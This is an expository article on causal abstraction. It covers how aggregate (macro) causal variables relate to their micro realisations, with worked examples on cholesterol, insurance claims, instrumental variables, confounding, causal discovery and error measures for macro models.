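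We may also be uncertain about which micro state actually occurred. A doctor knows that a patient has medium total cholesterol and heart disease, and wants to know whether the patient would have been ill with a low total. Only one micro state gives a low total, but the doctor doesn't know which kind of cholesterol is high now. High LDL with heart disease occurs in 0.32 × 0.8 = 25.6% of people, and high HDL with heart disease in 0.12 × 0.1 = 1.2%. The patient therefore has high LDL with probability 0.256/0.268 ≈ 0.955.

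Suppose a person's resistance U₃ is the same whatever their cholesterol, as in the equations at the start. A patient with high LDL would still have been ill with probability 0.5. A patient who fell ill despite high HDL has a U₃ below 0.1, so they would certainly have been ill at the low-total threshold of 0.4. The overall probability that the patient would still have been ill is therefore 0.955 × 0.5 + 0.045 × 1 ≈ 0.52.

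### Keeping the hidden component fixed

A customer of the first insurance company had a cheap plan, and the company refused their claim. The data scientist doesn't know whether the plan was x₁, under which 90% of claims succeed, or x₂, under which 10% do. Would the claim have succeeded if the customer had had a cheap plan?

The customer did have a cheap plan, so the answer has to be no. Any other answer would break modus ponens, the rule that if A is true, and C would be true if A were true, then C is true. Most theorists accept this rule for simple counterfactuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*.

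Drawing a new plan at random gives a different answer. At this company, 80% of cheap-plan customers have x₁ and 20% have x₂. The proportion with x₁ and a refused claim is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the proportion with x₂ and a refused claim is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The customer, whose claim was refused, therefore had x₁ with probability 0.08/0.26 = 4/13 and x₂ with probability 9/13. If the new plan is the same as the old one, the claim is refused again. Otherwise it has the new plan's usual chance of being accepted, because outcomes under different plans are independent in this model.

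| Actual plan | New plan | Probability of this pair | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 4/13 × 0.8 ≈ 0.246 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₂ | 4/13 × 0.2 ≈ 0.062 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 9/13 × 0.8 ≈ 0.554 | 0.9 | 0.498 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 9/13 × 0.2 ≈ 0.138 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to about 0.50. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the customer had the bad cheap plan and the redraw replaced it with the good one. The result would be correct for a different question, namely what would have happened if the company had reassigned the customer's cheap plan at random. (If one random number determined the outcome under every plan, the result would be 0.49.)

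The claim fails again in Xia and Bareinboim's macro model, which is the right answer. The hidden component (the name of the cheap plan) counts as an unobserved cause, so it is the same in the actual and imagined worlds.

Their Appendix B, which explains how to translate macro interventions into micro ones, doesn't fully guarantee this result. It draws one plan for each price category that a question sets, and reuses that plan whenever the question sets the same category again. If someone asks whether two different claims would both succeed on a cheap plan, the answer therefore considers both claims under the same plan. But this rule covers only plans set by an intervention, and this customer got their actual plan without one. The appendix draws the imagined plan from weights that depend on the company but not on the customer's actual plan.

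The appendix's rule, applied literally to the micro model, gives 0.50 for the refused claim, while the macro model gives zero. This is an exception to the paper's theorem that the two models agree on every counterfactual. The exception disappears if the hidden component is the customer's actual plan whenever that plan is cheap.

The appendix does not tie the hidden component to the actual plan, because some customers have the expensive plan and there may be a shared unobserved cause. In this example, a combined rule avoids both problems by letting customers with a cheap plan keep it and giving those with the expensive plan a random draw from their company's usual mix of cheap plans.

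At the first company, 40% of customers keep x₁ and 10% keep x₂. The other 50% have the expensive plan, and the draw gives x₁ to four-fifths of them. In total, 80% have x₁, so the success rate is 0.74, as before. The hidden component also has the same distribution among the company's cheap-plan and expensive-plan customers, so it doesn't link price category to approval. For a customer whose claim failed on a cheap plan, the answer is still "refused".

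A customer whose claim failed on the expensive plan has no actual cheap plan to keep, so drawing one at random is appropriate. In Xia and Bareinboim's model, the claim would have succeeded on a cheap plan with probability 0.74. If one random number determined the outcome under every plan, that probability would be zero, because a claim that fails under a plan with a 90% success rate would also fail under both cheap plans, which have lower success rates. The answer here therefore depends on the choice of equations, which hardly affected the redraw for the cheap-plan customer.

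### "If A or B had been done"

"If the customer had had a cheap plan" means "if the customer had had x₁ or x₂". Philosophers call this a counterfactual with a disjunctive antecedent (the antecedent is the "if" part). The usual do-operator sets a variable to a single value, so it can't handle "x₁ or x₂".

Such sentences have several interpretations, which can give different answers. The table applies them to the claim that the candidate, who now earns £15,000, would have earned less with no education.

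| Interpretation | Result |
|---|---|
| The claim is true only if it holds under every realisation | False, since working would have led to £20,000 |
| The claim is true if it holds in the most similar world | True if the most similar world keeps experience at five years, false if it keeps leisure at zero |
| Report the range | £10,000 to £20,000, so the claim is undecided |
| Use the mixture | The claim is true with probability 2/3 |

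#### Requiring every realisation to agree

Briggs's *Interventionist counterfactuals* (2012) extends causal models to disjunctive antecedents by requiring the consequent to hold under each intervention that realizes the antecedent. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, explain the rule with the example of a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier or the other had not fired.

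Briggs's rule considers three interventions: stopping the first soldier, stopping the second, and stopping both. The prisoner lives only if both hold their fire, so "the prisoner would have lived" is false. "The prisoner would have died" is also false, because the prisoner survives in the third case. (The two cheap plans have no equivalent of the third case, because a customer can't have both.)

Beckers and colleagues apply the same standard to constraints. A claim about an intervention that disconnects some variables is true only if it holds for every value those variables could take.

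This rule doesn't need weights, but it often supports neither a claim nor its opposite. It treats a one-in-a-million realisation the same as an almost certain one. The rule and the mixture agree when every realisation has nonzero weight and the mixture makes the outcome certain, because every realisation must then lead to that outcome.

Briggs also shows that modus ponens can fail when one counterfactual contains another. In the firing squad example, the sentence "if the first soldier had fired, then if the captain had given no signal, the prisoner would have died" is true, because an intervention that makes the first soldier fire also cuts the soldier's link to the captain, so the soldier fires even without a signal. The first soldier did fire, so modus ponens would imply that the prisoner would have died without the signal. That conclusion is false, because without the signal neither soldier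 would have fired.

Setting a variable to the value it already has can therefore change the answer to a further "what if" question, even though it changes nothing by itself. For this reason, *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores alternatives to the idea that counterfactuals are about the nearest possible worlds.

#### The most similar world

The older approach of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis considers the possible worlds where the antecedent is true and evaluates the counterfactual in those most similar to the actual world. It gives the right answer for the refused claim, because no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. For the salary, someone still has to decide whether a world with the same experience is more similar than one with the same leisure.

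Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, discusses an old objection to this approach. On a hot summer day, someone says that a match would have been cancelled if it had rained or snowed. Listeners infer that it would have been cancelled if it had snowed. But rain is a smaller departure from a hot day than snow is, so the most similar worlds where it rains or snows may all be rainy. The sentence could then be true even if the match would have gone ahead in snow.

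If snow has any weight in the mixture, and the mixture makes cancellation certain, listeners can infer that snow would have led to cancellation. They can't draw such conclusions from a lower probability. For example, they can't tell from the 74% success rate for cheap plans at the first company that the rates for the two plans are 90% and 10%.

Rosella and Sprenger average the probability of the outcome over the interventions that would make the antecedent true. They weight by similarity, so interventions that change the original model less count for more. These weights needn't match how likely each intervention would have been. In the salary example, the employer wants to know what this candidate would probably have done with the time, and the country is better evidence of that than the size of the change to the model.

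Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* argues that antecedents frequently leave the intervention underspecified, and that this is a general difficulty for theories based on interventions. An antecedent can be ambiguous even without an "or", as in "If the candidate had had no education".

#### Pearl's stochastic policy

In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) examines what the similarity approach implies for decisions. He uses Lewis's method of imaging, which assigns a probability to each possible world. Supposing that A is true means moving the probability of each world where A is false to the worlds most similar to it where A is true.

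Pearl shows that this reproduces the ordinary do-operator under two conditions. Worlds with the same history must count as equally similar, and they must receive probability in proportion to what they already had. Under the same conditions, imaging also gives a result for "x₁ or x₂":

P(y | do(x₁ or x₂)) = Σ_z P(z) · [P(x₁ | z) · P(y | x₁, z) + P(x₂ | z) · P(y | x₂, z)] / [P(x₁ | z) + P(x₂ | z)],

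where z stands for the variables that the action doesn't affect. If z is the insurance company, this is the mixture with company-dependent weights that Xia and Bareinboim use, and it gives the same overall success rate of 0.5. Pearl interprets the formula as a policy in which an agent observes z and then chooses between x₁ and x₂ at random, in the ratio of their usual probabilities. He warns that this may not be the policy the speaker has in mind.

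In his example, a group of diners had a terrible meal and wish they had asked their taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of passengers to the first restaurant, where the group ate, and 10% to each of the others. With only this information, imaging gives the second and third restaurants a probability of one half each.

Now suppose there are two types of driver. One in ten is on the third restaurant's payroll and takes everyone there. The rest take 8/9 of their passengers to the first restaurant and 1/9 to the second. The overall proportions are still 80%, 10% and 10%. But if passengers rule out the first restaurant, drivers on the payroll go to the third and the others go to the second, so the probability of ending up at the second restaurant is 0.90 instead of 0.50.

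Pearl presents the disagreement as a debate. A defender of imaging replies that one half is the best estimate until someone learns more about the drivers, and that the answer should change then. A defender of structural models prefers to report the range between the effects of the two options, and argues that getting a single number requires modeling how each driver reacts to having fewer choices.

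The figure of 0.90 is an average over all drivers, so it applies to a new passenger who hails a taxi at random. The diners in the story have more evidence, because their driver took them to the first restaurant, where drivers on the payroll never go. Their driver is therefore not on the payroll, and would certainly have taken them to the second restaurant if they had ruled out the first.

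## Estimating a macro effect when the micro variables are not recorded

Researchers who study an aggregate often have no records of its components. They may know each patient's total cholesterol but not their HDL and LDL levels, or how many years people spent at school but not what they learned there. They can still estimate an effect from an experiment or existing data, but it is the effect of some mixture of realisations, and they may not know which mixture.

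### What a randomised trial measures

The data from a randomised trial on total cholesterol don't show how the treatment changed HDL and LDL. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but it doesn't affect which micro states the treatment produces. If a team brings its patients to a medium total by giving 30% of them a diet that raises LDL and 70% a drug that raises HDL, it will find a heart disease rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

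A second team gives the diet to 80% of its patients and the drug to the rest, and finds a rate of 66%. The rate without any intervention is 48.4%, so the first team reports that a medium total prevents heart disease and the second reports that it causes heart disease, although both ran their trials correctly. If the two trials are the same size, a meta-analyst who pools them gets 48.5% and concludes that a medium total makes almost no difference. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden differences of this kind may help explain why some experiments in medicine and psychology don't replicate, and why experiments sometimes disagree with observational studies.

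### Multiple versions of treatment

Epidemiologists call this difficulty the problem of multiple versions of treatment. They usually work with potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each possible treatment. *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) notes that this framework generally assumes, often without stating it, that a treatment has only one version. The assumption is part of what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption. In Rubin's wording, quoted in *Lost in Aggregation*, a person's outcome under a treatment has to be the same "no matter what mechanism is used" to assign it. VanderWeele calls this requirement treatment variation irrelevance. Like the invariance condition, it concerns each person's outcome, not just the average.

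Researchers need such an assumption to get from data to potential outcomes. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* explains this with the example of starting to breastfeed. Among mothers who start, some stop before three months and some supplement their breast milk. Mothers persuaded by a programme to start might breastfeed for different lengths of time and in different ways from those who start on their own, so their babies' weight at three months could differ from what existing data would predict.

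Hernán and Taubman made a similar argument about obesity in 2008. Many studies had estimated how much obesity shortens life, but they didn't specify how anyone would change a person's body mass index (BMI). Different ways of reaching the same BMI may have different effects on mortality, so the studies' question had no single answer.

#### What data can show without the assumption

*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* discusses liver transplants, where the versions are donor livers of different quality. Suppose 70% of a hospital's transplant patients get a good liver, with a 0.9 chance of surviving for five years, and 30% get a poor one, with a 0.6 chance. Overall, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% survive. If the hospital chooses by lot who gets a transplant, its data identify this survival rate for "a transplant with this hospital's usual livers", even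 if nobody recorded the quality of the livers.

VanderWeele and Hernán give conditions under which data identify several kinds of effect when there are multiple versions:

- the overall effect of the treatment
- its effect on the people who received it
- the difference between one version and another
- the effect of the treatment when the versions follow a distribution chosen in advance

The last of these is a mixture with chosen weights, and computing it for the hospital requires records of which patient got which liver. With those records, an analyst could predict that survival would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72% at a hospital where only 40% of the livers are good. The analyst would also have to adjust for anything that influenced both the choice of liver and survival. If surgeons gave the good livers to the healthiest patients, part of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 would be due to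 the patients' health. The transplant lottery doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't decide who gets which liver.

The effect on people who received a transplant is easier to estimate, because the analyst observes how long they survived and only has to work out how long they would have survived without one. As the transplant paper points out, there is only one way not to have a transplant. But how long a patient on the waiting list would live with a transplant depends on which liver they receive.

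VanderWeele and Hernán also describe settings in which ignoring the versions is harmless. For instance, the hospital could use the 81% figure to plan its own future work, as long as it expected to receive the same mix of livers and to choose patients for each kind in a similar way.

### Instrumental variables

When researchers can't run an experiment, they often look for an instrument, something that changes the treatment and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Angrist and Krueger (1991) used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. Under American school rules, pupils born early in the year started school at an older age, so they could legally leave with less schooling. Other researchers have used restaurant prices as an instrument for calorie intake, and genes for body mass index.

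An instrument must be associated with the treatment (relevance), share no common cause with the outcome (exchangeability), and affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). To estimate the treatment's effect, the researcher divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If being born later in the year added 0.1 years of schooling and £50 to annual wages, the estimate would be £500 in annual wages for each year of schooling. Unobserved causes of both schooling and wages don't bias this ratio, because they are unrelated to the instrument.

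*Lost in Aggregation* works out what the ratio measures when the treatment is an aggregate. In its model, I is the instrument, U is an unobserved common cause, and the components A₁, …, Aₖ make up the treatment A:

Aⱼ = δⱼI + γⱼU + noise

A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ

Y = β₁A₁ + … + βₖAₖ + γU + noise

Raising the instrument by one unit raises component j by δⱼ. The treatment therefore rises by the sum of the αⱼδⱼ, and the outcome by the sum of the βⱼδⱼ. The instrumental variable (IV) estimate, given enough data, is

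(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ).

The effect of an intervention on the aggregate is β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ, where dⱼ is the change in component j per unit change in the aggregate (see the discussion of weights above). The d's describe the policy, whereas the δ's in the IV formula describe the instrument.

#### A worked example

To apply this to cholesterol, suppose HDL and LDL are continuous quantities that add up to total cholesterol, so α₁ = α₂ = 1. Each unit of HDL lowers a score for heart risk by 1, and each unit of LDL raises it by 2. The effect of one more unit of total cholesterol then depends on where it comes from:

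| Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | 2 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| +2 | −1 | −4 |

The instrument is a gene variant. Each copy raises HDL by 1 and LDL by 3, so total cholesterol rises by 4 and the risk score by −1 + 6 = 5. The IV estimate is 5/4 = 1.25, which isn't the effect of any of the four policies in the table. A variant that raised HDL by 3 and LDL by 1 would give an estimate of (−3 + 2)/4 = −0.25. Two research groups with different instruments, both good, could therefore disagree about whether cholesterol is harmful.

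The estimate also differs from the effect with natural weights. If the unobserved cause raises each component by one unit and all variances are 1, an extra unit of total cholesterol in the population consists on average of about 0.32 units of HDL and 0.68 units of LDL, so the effect with natural weights is about 1.05.

More data doesn't bring the estimate closer to the effect of the policy. In one of the paper's simulations, the instrument raises both components equally, while the policy changes them by d = (2, −1). If the component effects are −1 and 2, the estimate approaches 0.5 as the sample grows, but the policy's effect is −4.

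Economists already know that different instruments can give different estimates because they affect different groups of people. For instance, an estimate that uses quarter of birth as the instrument reflects people who leave school as soon as the law allows. When the treatment is an aggregate, the estimates can differ even if everyone responds identically, because each instrument changes a different mix of components within the same person.

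#### When the estimate is right

With two components that simply add up, the difference between the policy's effect and the IV estimate is

(β₁ − β₂) × (d₁ − s₁),

where s₁ = δ₁/(δ₁ + δ₂) is the first component's share of the change that the instrument causes. In the example, s₁ is 1/4. For the policy that raises HDL by 2 and lowers LDL by 1, the difference is (−3) × (2 − 0.25) = −5.25, which takes the estimate of 1.25 to the true effect of −4.

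The difference is zero if either bracket is zero. The first bracket is zero if both components have the same effect. More generally, the condition is βⱼ = ταⱼ for every component j, with the same τ, which *Lost in Aggregation* calls proportional aggregation. Every policy then has effect τ, and the estimate equals τ. In the education example, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise wages by the same amount as an extra year of high school.

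The second bracket is zero if the policy changes the components in the same ratio as the instrument does. The paper calls such a policy an instrument-tuned intervention. To match the first gene variant, the policy would have to raise LDL by three units for every unit it raises HDL. The effect would then be 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 2 = 1.25, which matches the estimate. With more than two components, other policies may also match the estimate for particular values of the β's, but only the tuned policy matches it for all values.

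The paper calls both conditions contrived. If the first held, there would be no reason to worry about components. The second, it argues, would require either an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects each component. This seems too pessimistic when the policy resembles the instrument. A drug that acts on the same protein as the gene variant might well change HDL and LDL in a similar ratio, and a law that raises the school leaving age adds the same kind of schooling as a later birthday does. The researcher still has to argue for that similarity, and the argument wouldn't justify using the estimate for a drug that works differently or for more kindergarten.

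Approximate knowledge can also be enough. If the policy lowers neither component, d₁ is between 0 and 1. If the effects of the two components also differ by at most 0.2, then with s₁ = 1/4 the estimate is off by at most 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Both limits are necessary, because without a limit on d₁ even a small difference between the effects can produce an error of any size.

#### Can the data reveal the problem?

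The hidden components look like a violation of the exclusion restriction to a researcher who sees only total cholesterol. *Lost in Aggregation* proves that, if all the noise is normally distributed, a model with an ordinary treatment and a direct effect of the instrument on the outcome would produce exactly the same data. In the worked example with unit variances, this model has a treatment effect of 0.5 and a direct effect of 3 for each copy of the gene. Four units of cholesterol then contribute 2 to the risk score and the gene contributes 3, for the same total of 5.

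Standard methods for correcting a direct effect don't solve this problem. A perfect correction would give 0.5, which is right for a policy that raises HDL and LDL equally and wrong for the other three policies in the table. If the gene raised both components equally, the direct effect in the substitute model would be zero, so the exclusion restriction would appear to hold. The estimate of 0.5 would still be wrong for those three policies.

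Researchers with two or more instruments can use the Sargan test, which checks whether the instruments give the same estimate. The two gene variants above give 1.25 and −0.25, so with enough data the test would detect a problem. It would not detect one if the second variant raised HDL by 2 and LDL by 6, because both variants would then change HDL and LDL in the same ratio and give an estimate of 1.25.

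The test also needs strong instruments. *Lost in Aggregation* tried it on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations, with two components whose effects ranged from equal to very different. The test worked as expected with two strong instruments. With one strong and one weak instrument, it usually missed differences between the effects at a significance level of 1%, and did somewhat better at 50%. With two weak instruments, it was practically useless at either level. The paper recommends using strong instruments and a large significance level, which gives many false alarms but misses fewer real differences.

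This difficulty arises only when the treatment is an aggregate. If the treatment is a single quantity and the outcome is an aggregate, the estimate is a weighted sum of the treatment's effects on each part of the outcome.

### Paradoxical confounding

Researchers without an instrument often compare people who already have different values of the aggregate. This is safe if nothing confounds the relation between the aggregate and the outcome. Zhu and colleagues show that, for an aggregate, whether a relation is confounded also depends on the choice of realisation. They say that there is macro confounding if

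P(Ȳ | X̄ = x) ≠ P(Ȳ | do(X̄ = x)) for some x,

where X̄ is the aggregate cause and Ȳ the aggregate outcome. In words, setting the aggregate to a value has a different result from finding it there.

The two shops described earlier sell one product at £10 and another at £2, and their records show £6 of extra revenue for each extra item sold. Owner A's experiment uses natural weights and also gives £6. Owner B's experiment gives £2 because it changes only the sales of the second product.

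Anyone who compared owner B's experiment with the records would normally suspect a hidden common cause that raises both sales and revenue and accounts for the missing £4. No such cause exists at the level of individual products. But owner B's result implies a macro equation with £2 for each item, and the equation needs another term to make the revenue come out right:

revenue = 2 × (total items) + 8 × (items of the first product).

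The last term behaves like a confounder. In the records, sales of the first product tend to be high when the total is high, whereas in owner B's experiment their average is the same whatever the total.

The apparent amount of confounding depends on how the experiment adds items. If a share t of each extra item comes from the first product, an extra item adds £(2 + 8t) to revenue, which matches the records only if t is one half. If the owner sold one fewer of the first product and two more of the second, total sales would rise by one item and revenue would fall by £6.

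For some experiments, no macro model with a hidden common cause can explain the results. Suppose a third owner sets the total by selling only the first product. Revenue is then exactly £10 times the total. If a macro equation gave exactly one revenue for each total, recorded revenue would be the same on all days with the same total. But it varies, because the usual mix of products changes from day to day.

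#### Confounding that disappears

The reverse can also happen. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, customers who buy an item on promotion also buy one at full price. Suppose that promotional items cost £1, that full prices are £10 and £2 as before, and that all full-price sales happen this way. Promotions are now a real common cause, because they bring in money themselves and also increase full-price sales. In the records, each extra full-price item goes with £7 of extra revenue, £6 from the item itself and £1 from the promotional item sold with it.

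If the owner sold more full-price items in the usual mix, without more promotions, revenue would rise by only £6 per item, and the owner could discover the confounding. But if the first product made up five-eighths of the extra sales, revenue would rise by 5/8 × 10 + 3/8 × 2 = £7 per item. With a suitable amount of random switching between the products, the whole distribution of revenue would match the records, and the relation would look unconfounded. This works because the full prices differ. If both products cost £6, every mix would give £6 per item, and the discrepancy with the records would remain.

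Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for variables with finitely many values. If the macro variables are coarse enough, then for any choice of weights other than the natural ones, there are micro models in which confounding disappears at the macro level. So when the cause being studied is an aggregate, agreement between an experiment and observational data is weaker evidence against a common cause.

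#### Natural weights and adjustment

With natural weights, an unconfounded micro relation between one cause and one effect stays unconfounded at the macro level. Zhu and colleagues ask how far this extends to models with more variables.

The simplest extension is a chain, X → Y → Z, with macro variables X̄, Ȳ and Z̄. The natural weights for setting Ȳ could be the usual frequencies of the micro states among all cases with that value of Ȳ, or only among those that also have the same X̄. The two choices have the same effect on Z̄ exactly when X̄ doesn't help predict Z̄ once Ȳ is known. If this condition holds, the chain X̄ → Ȳ → Z̄ is a valid macro model for natural interventions. Researchers can check the condition with macro data alone. It fails in the insurance model because knowing the company still helps predict whether a claim succeeds, even among customers with cheap plans.

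Now suppose X affects both Y and Z, and Y also affects Z. The standard way to estimate the effect of Y in such a model is the backdoor adjustment, which the insurance example used to adjust for the company. At the macro level, it relies on the equation

P(Z̄ | do(Ȳ = y), X̄ = x) = P(Z̄ | Ȳ = y, X̄ = x)

Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds when the weights equal the usual mix among cases with the same Ȳ and X̄, provided X̄ removes all confounding between the micro state of Y and Z̄. The result extends to larger graphs.

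Suppose researchers study the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease and adjust for whether a patient is over sixty. If eighty-year-olds have more LDL than sixty-five-year-olds and also more heart disease for other reasons, comparing patients within the older group doesn't remove the confounding, and the condition fails. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is strong, because it refers to the micro state. Researchers who haven't recorded HDL and LDL can't check it directly and have to argue for it from what they know about the system.

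### Causal discovery when manipulations may be ambiguous

All of these methods assume that the researcher knows roughly which variables affect which. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn this from the data by checking which variables are independent, either on their own or once others are known. Spirtes and Scheines consider a case where researchers record total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 (which HDL causes) and Disease 2 (which LDL causes), but not HDL or LDL. They examine what such an algorithm could establish with unlimited data if it also has to allow for unobserved common causes.

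The table combines their results for the two cholesterol examples. In the original example, the two ways of having medium total cholesterol carry different risks of heart disease, and in the second they carry the same risk. "Clear" means that the algorithm assumes every manipulation is unambiguous, and "ambiguous" means that it allows for ambiguous manipulations.

| Effect of | On | Original, clear | Original, ambiguous | Second, clear | Second, ambiguous |
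|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 or 2 | the other of the two | none | none | none | none |
| Disease 1 or 2 | total cholesterol or heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | same as conditioning | same as conditioning |
| Heart disease | Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
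| Heart disease | total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

The third row shows how the usual assumption leads to a mistake. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent of each other, but each is associated with total cholesterol. If total cholesterol caused both, they would normally be associated with each other too, so the algorithm infers that it causes neither. That inference is sound for an ordinary variable. But anyone who sets total cholesterol has to set HDL, which affects the rate of Disease 1. Once the algorithm allows for ambiguity, it correctly returns "can't tell".

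In the second example, the algorithm can still work out the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Patients with the same total have the same risk of heart disease whether or not they have Disease 1 or Disease 2. From this pattern it can infer that total cholesterol affects heart disease and that nothing confounds the relation, so the effect of setting the total is the rate among people who already have it. (For this, Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the faithfulness assumption described earlier.)

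In the original example, patients with a medium total are less likely to have heart disease if they also have Disease 1, as shown earlier, so the example doesn't have this pattern. Recording a side effect of one component can therefore show that the total leaves out something relevant, even if nobody measures the components. It doesn't show what is missing, because an ordinary common cause of Disease 1 and heart disease could produce the same association.

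Allowing for ambiguous manipulations reduces the number of definite answers from six to two out of twelve in the original example, and from eight to six in the second. In both examples, researchers can keep the existing algorithms and reinterpret their output with simple rules. When Disease 1 and Disease 2 are associated but become independent given another recorded variable, however, Spirtes and Scheines find no simple reinterpretation that is both reliable and informative about when total cholesterol has a definite effect. In every such example they examined, the data contained a sign that the algorithm didn't apply, so the algorithm could have returned "can't tell". They did not prove that the data always contain such a sign, and they left open whether a practical algorithm could be both correct and informative without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous.

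## Measuring the error of a macro model and repairing it

A macro model can fail the exact tests described earlier and still be useful. Real gases don't quite obey the ideal gas law, but people use it to understand and control them. Anyone who relies on an inexact model needs to know how wrong it can be. The answer depends on how one combines the errors from different realisations.

### Worst-case and expected error

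Beckers and colleagues illustrate their error measures with El Niño, an unusual warming of the equatorial Pacific. In their climate model, winds affect sea surface temperatures, and "El Niño" is one value of the coarse temperature variable.

Suppose someone sets the winds to a particular map. As in the exact tests, we can find the macro-level result through either the micro model or the macro model. The error is the distance between the two results.

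This error depends on which wind map brings about the coarse wind state and on the values of the unobserved causes, which Beckers and colleagues call the context. In the following made-up example, two wind maps count as "strong westerly winds", and the context is whether the deep ocean is warm or cool, which are equally likely. The macro model predicts El Niño whenever the deep ocean is warm.

| Wind map | Probability of this map | Warm deep ocean | Cool deep ocean |
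|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | El Niño | no El Niño |
| B | 1/4 | no El Niño | no El Niño |

The macro model is wrong only for map B with a warm ocean. If a wrong prediction counts as a distance of 1, the worst-case error over maps and contexts is 1. Averaging over contexts but taking the worst map gives 1/2. Averaging over both gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

Beckers and colleagues define all three versions. The average error of a micro intervention i over contexts is

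e(i) = Σᵤ P(u) · d( τ(M_micro(u, i)), M_macro(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) ),

where d is the distance between two macro states. The worst-case error is the largest e(i) among the allowed micro interventions. The expected error uses realisation weights:

maxₘ Σᵢ w(i | m) · e(i).

This measure averages the error over the realisations of each macro intervention m, then takes the largest of these averages. Both measures use the translation of the contexts, τ_U, that minimises the error.

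The expected error weights each realisation of a macro intervention by its probability, so bizarre ones don't dominate. A room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the heat more evenly. For people who don't mind small errors, Beckers and colleagues also define a version that gives the probability that the error is at least β.

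### The best prediction for a medium total

For heart disease, let the distance be 0 if the two models predict the same outcome for a person and 1 if they don't. If a macro model predicts a rate of 0.609 under a medium total, people in that model fall ill when U₃ (their resistance) is below 0.609. In the micro model, the threshold is 0.8 when LDL is the high component, so the models predict different outcomes for the 19.1% of people whose U₃ lies between 0.609 and 0.8. When HDL is the high component, the threshold is 0.1 and the predictions differ for 50.9% of people.

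The worst-case error is therefore 0.509, and the expected error under natural weights is 8/11 × 0.191 + 3/11 × 0.509 ≈ 0.278. Low and high totals each have only one realisation, so they cause no error, and these figures apply to the whole macro model. The table compares three predictions, and its last column gives the average squared difference in rates.

| Predicted rate | Worst-case error | Expected error | Mean squared error |
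|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| 0.609 | 0.509 | 0.278 | 0.097 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.191 | 0.134 |

Each prediction minimizes one of the error measures. The worst-case error depends only on the extremes, so it is lowest halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, at 0.45. The expected error is lowest at the weighted median, 0.8, because raising the prediction towards 0.8 brings it closer to the outcome with weight 8/11 and takes it further from the outcome with weight only 3/11. Squaring makes large errors count for more, and the expected squared error is lowest at the weighted average, 0.609.

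A prediction of 0.8 has a lower expected error than 0.609, even though only about 609 in 1,000 people would fall ill under natural weights. Predicting 0.8 could suit a doctor who wants to be close to the truth about whichever realisation a patient gets, but it would mislead someone planning hospital beds for the whole population. The planner needs to compare the prediction with the mixture, and by that standard 0.609 has no error.

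### Mean squared error over a set of interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a mean squared error to study when a group of agents, such as several AI systems, behaves like a single agent. Its simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries pollute. The macro model replaces each country's citizens with one agent with its own preferences.

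The interventions change what individual citizens want, as a tax might. A neural network learns to translate each intervention into a change in the countries' preferences. Training minimises the squared difference between the two models' pollution levels, over interventions drawn from a fixed distribution. Jørgensen and colleagues report mean absolute errors, next to a baseline that always predicts the pollution level that occurs without any intervention.

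| Voting rule | Error of the macro model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their vote's effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents works well under the first two rules. Under a random dictator it does worse than ignoring the interventions.

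A squared error has a part that no prediction can remove. For a medium total and a predicted rate p, the mean squared error under natural weights is

0.097 + (p − 0.609)².

A better prediction reduces only the last term. The 0.097 is the variance between the two realisations, and it remains as long as the macro variable merges them. Similarly, some of the error under a random dictator is probably unavoidable, because one predicted level can't match every citizen who might be drawn. A model with a low average error over a fixed distribution can also still have large errors on interventions that are rare in that distribution.

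### Comparing whole distributions

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* averages over realisations before it measures the error. For each macro intervention, it draws a realisation from the intervention kernel, runs the micro model and translates the outcome to the macro level. It then compares the resulting distribution with the macro model's distribution.

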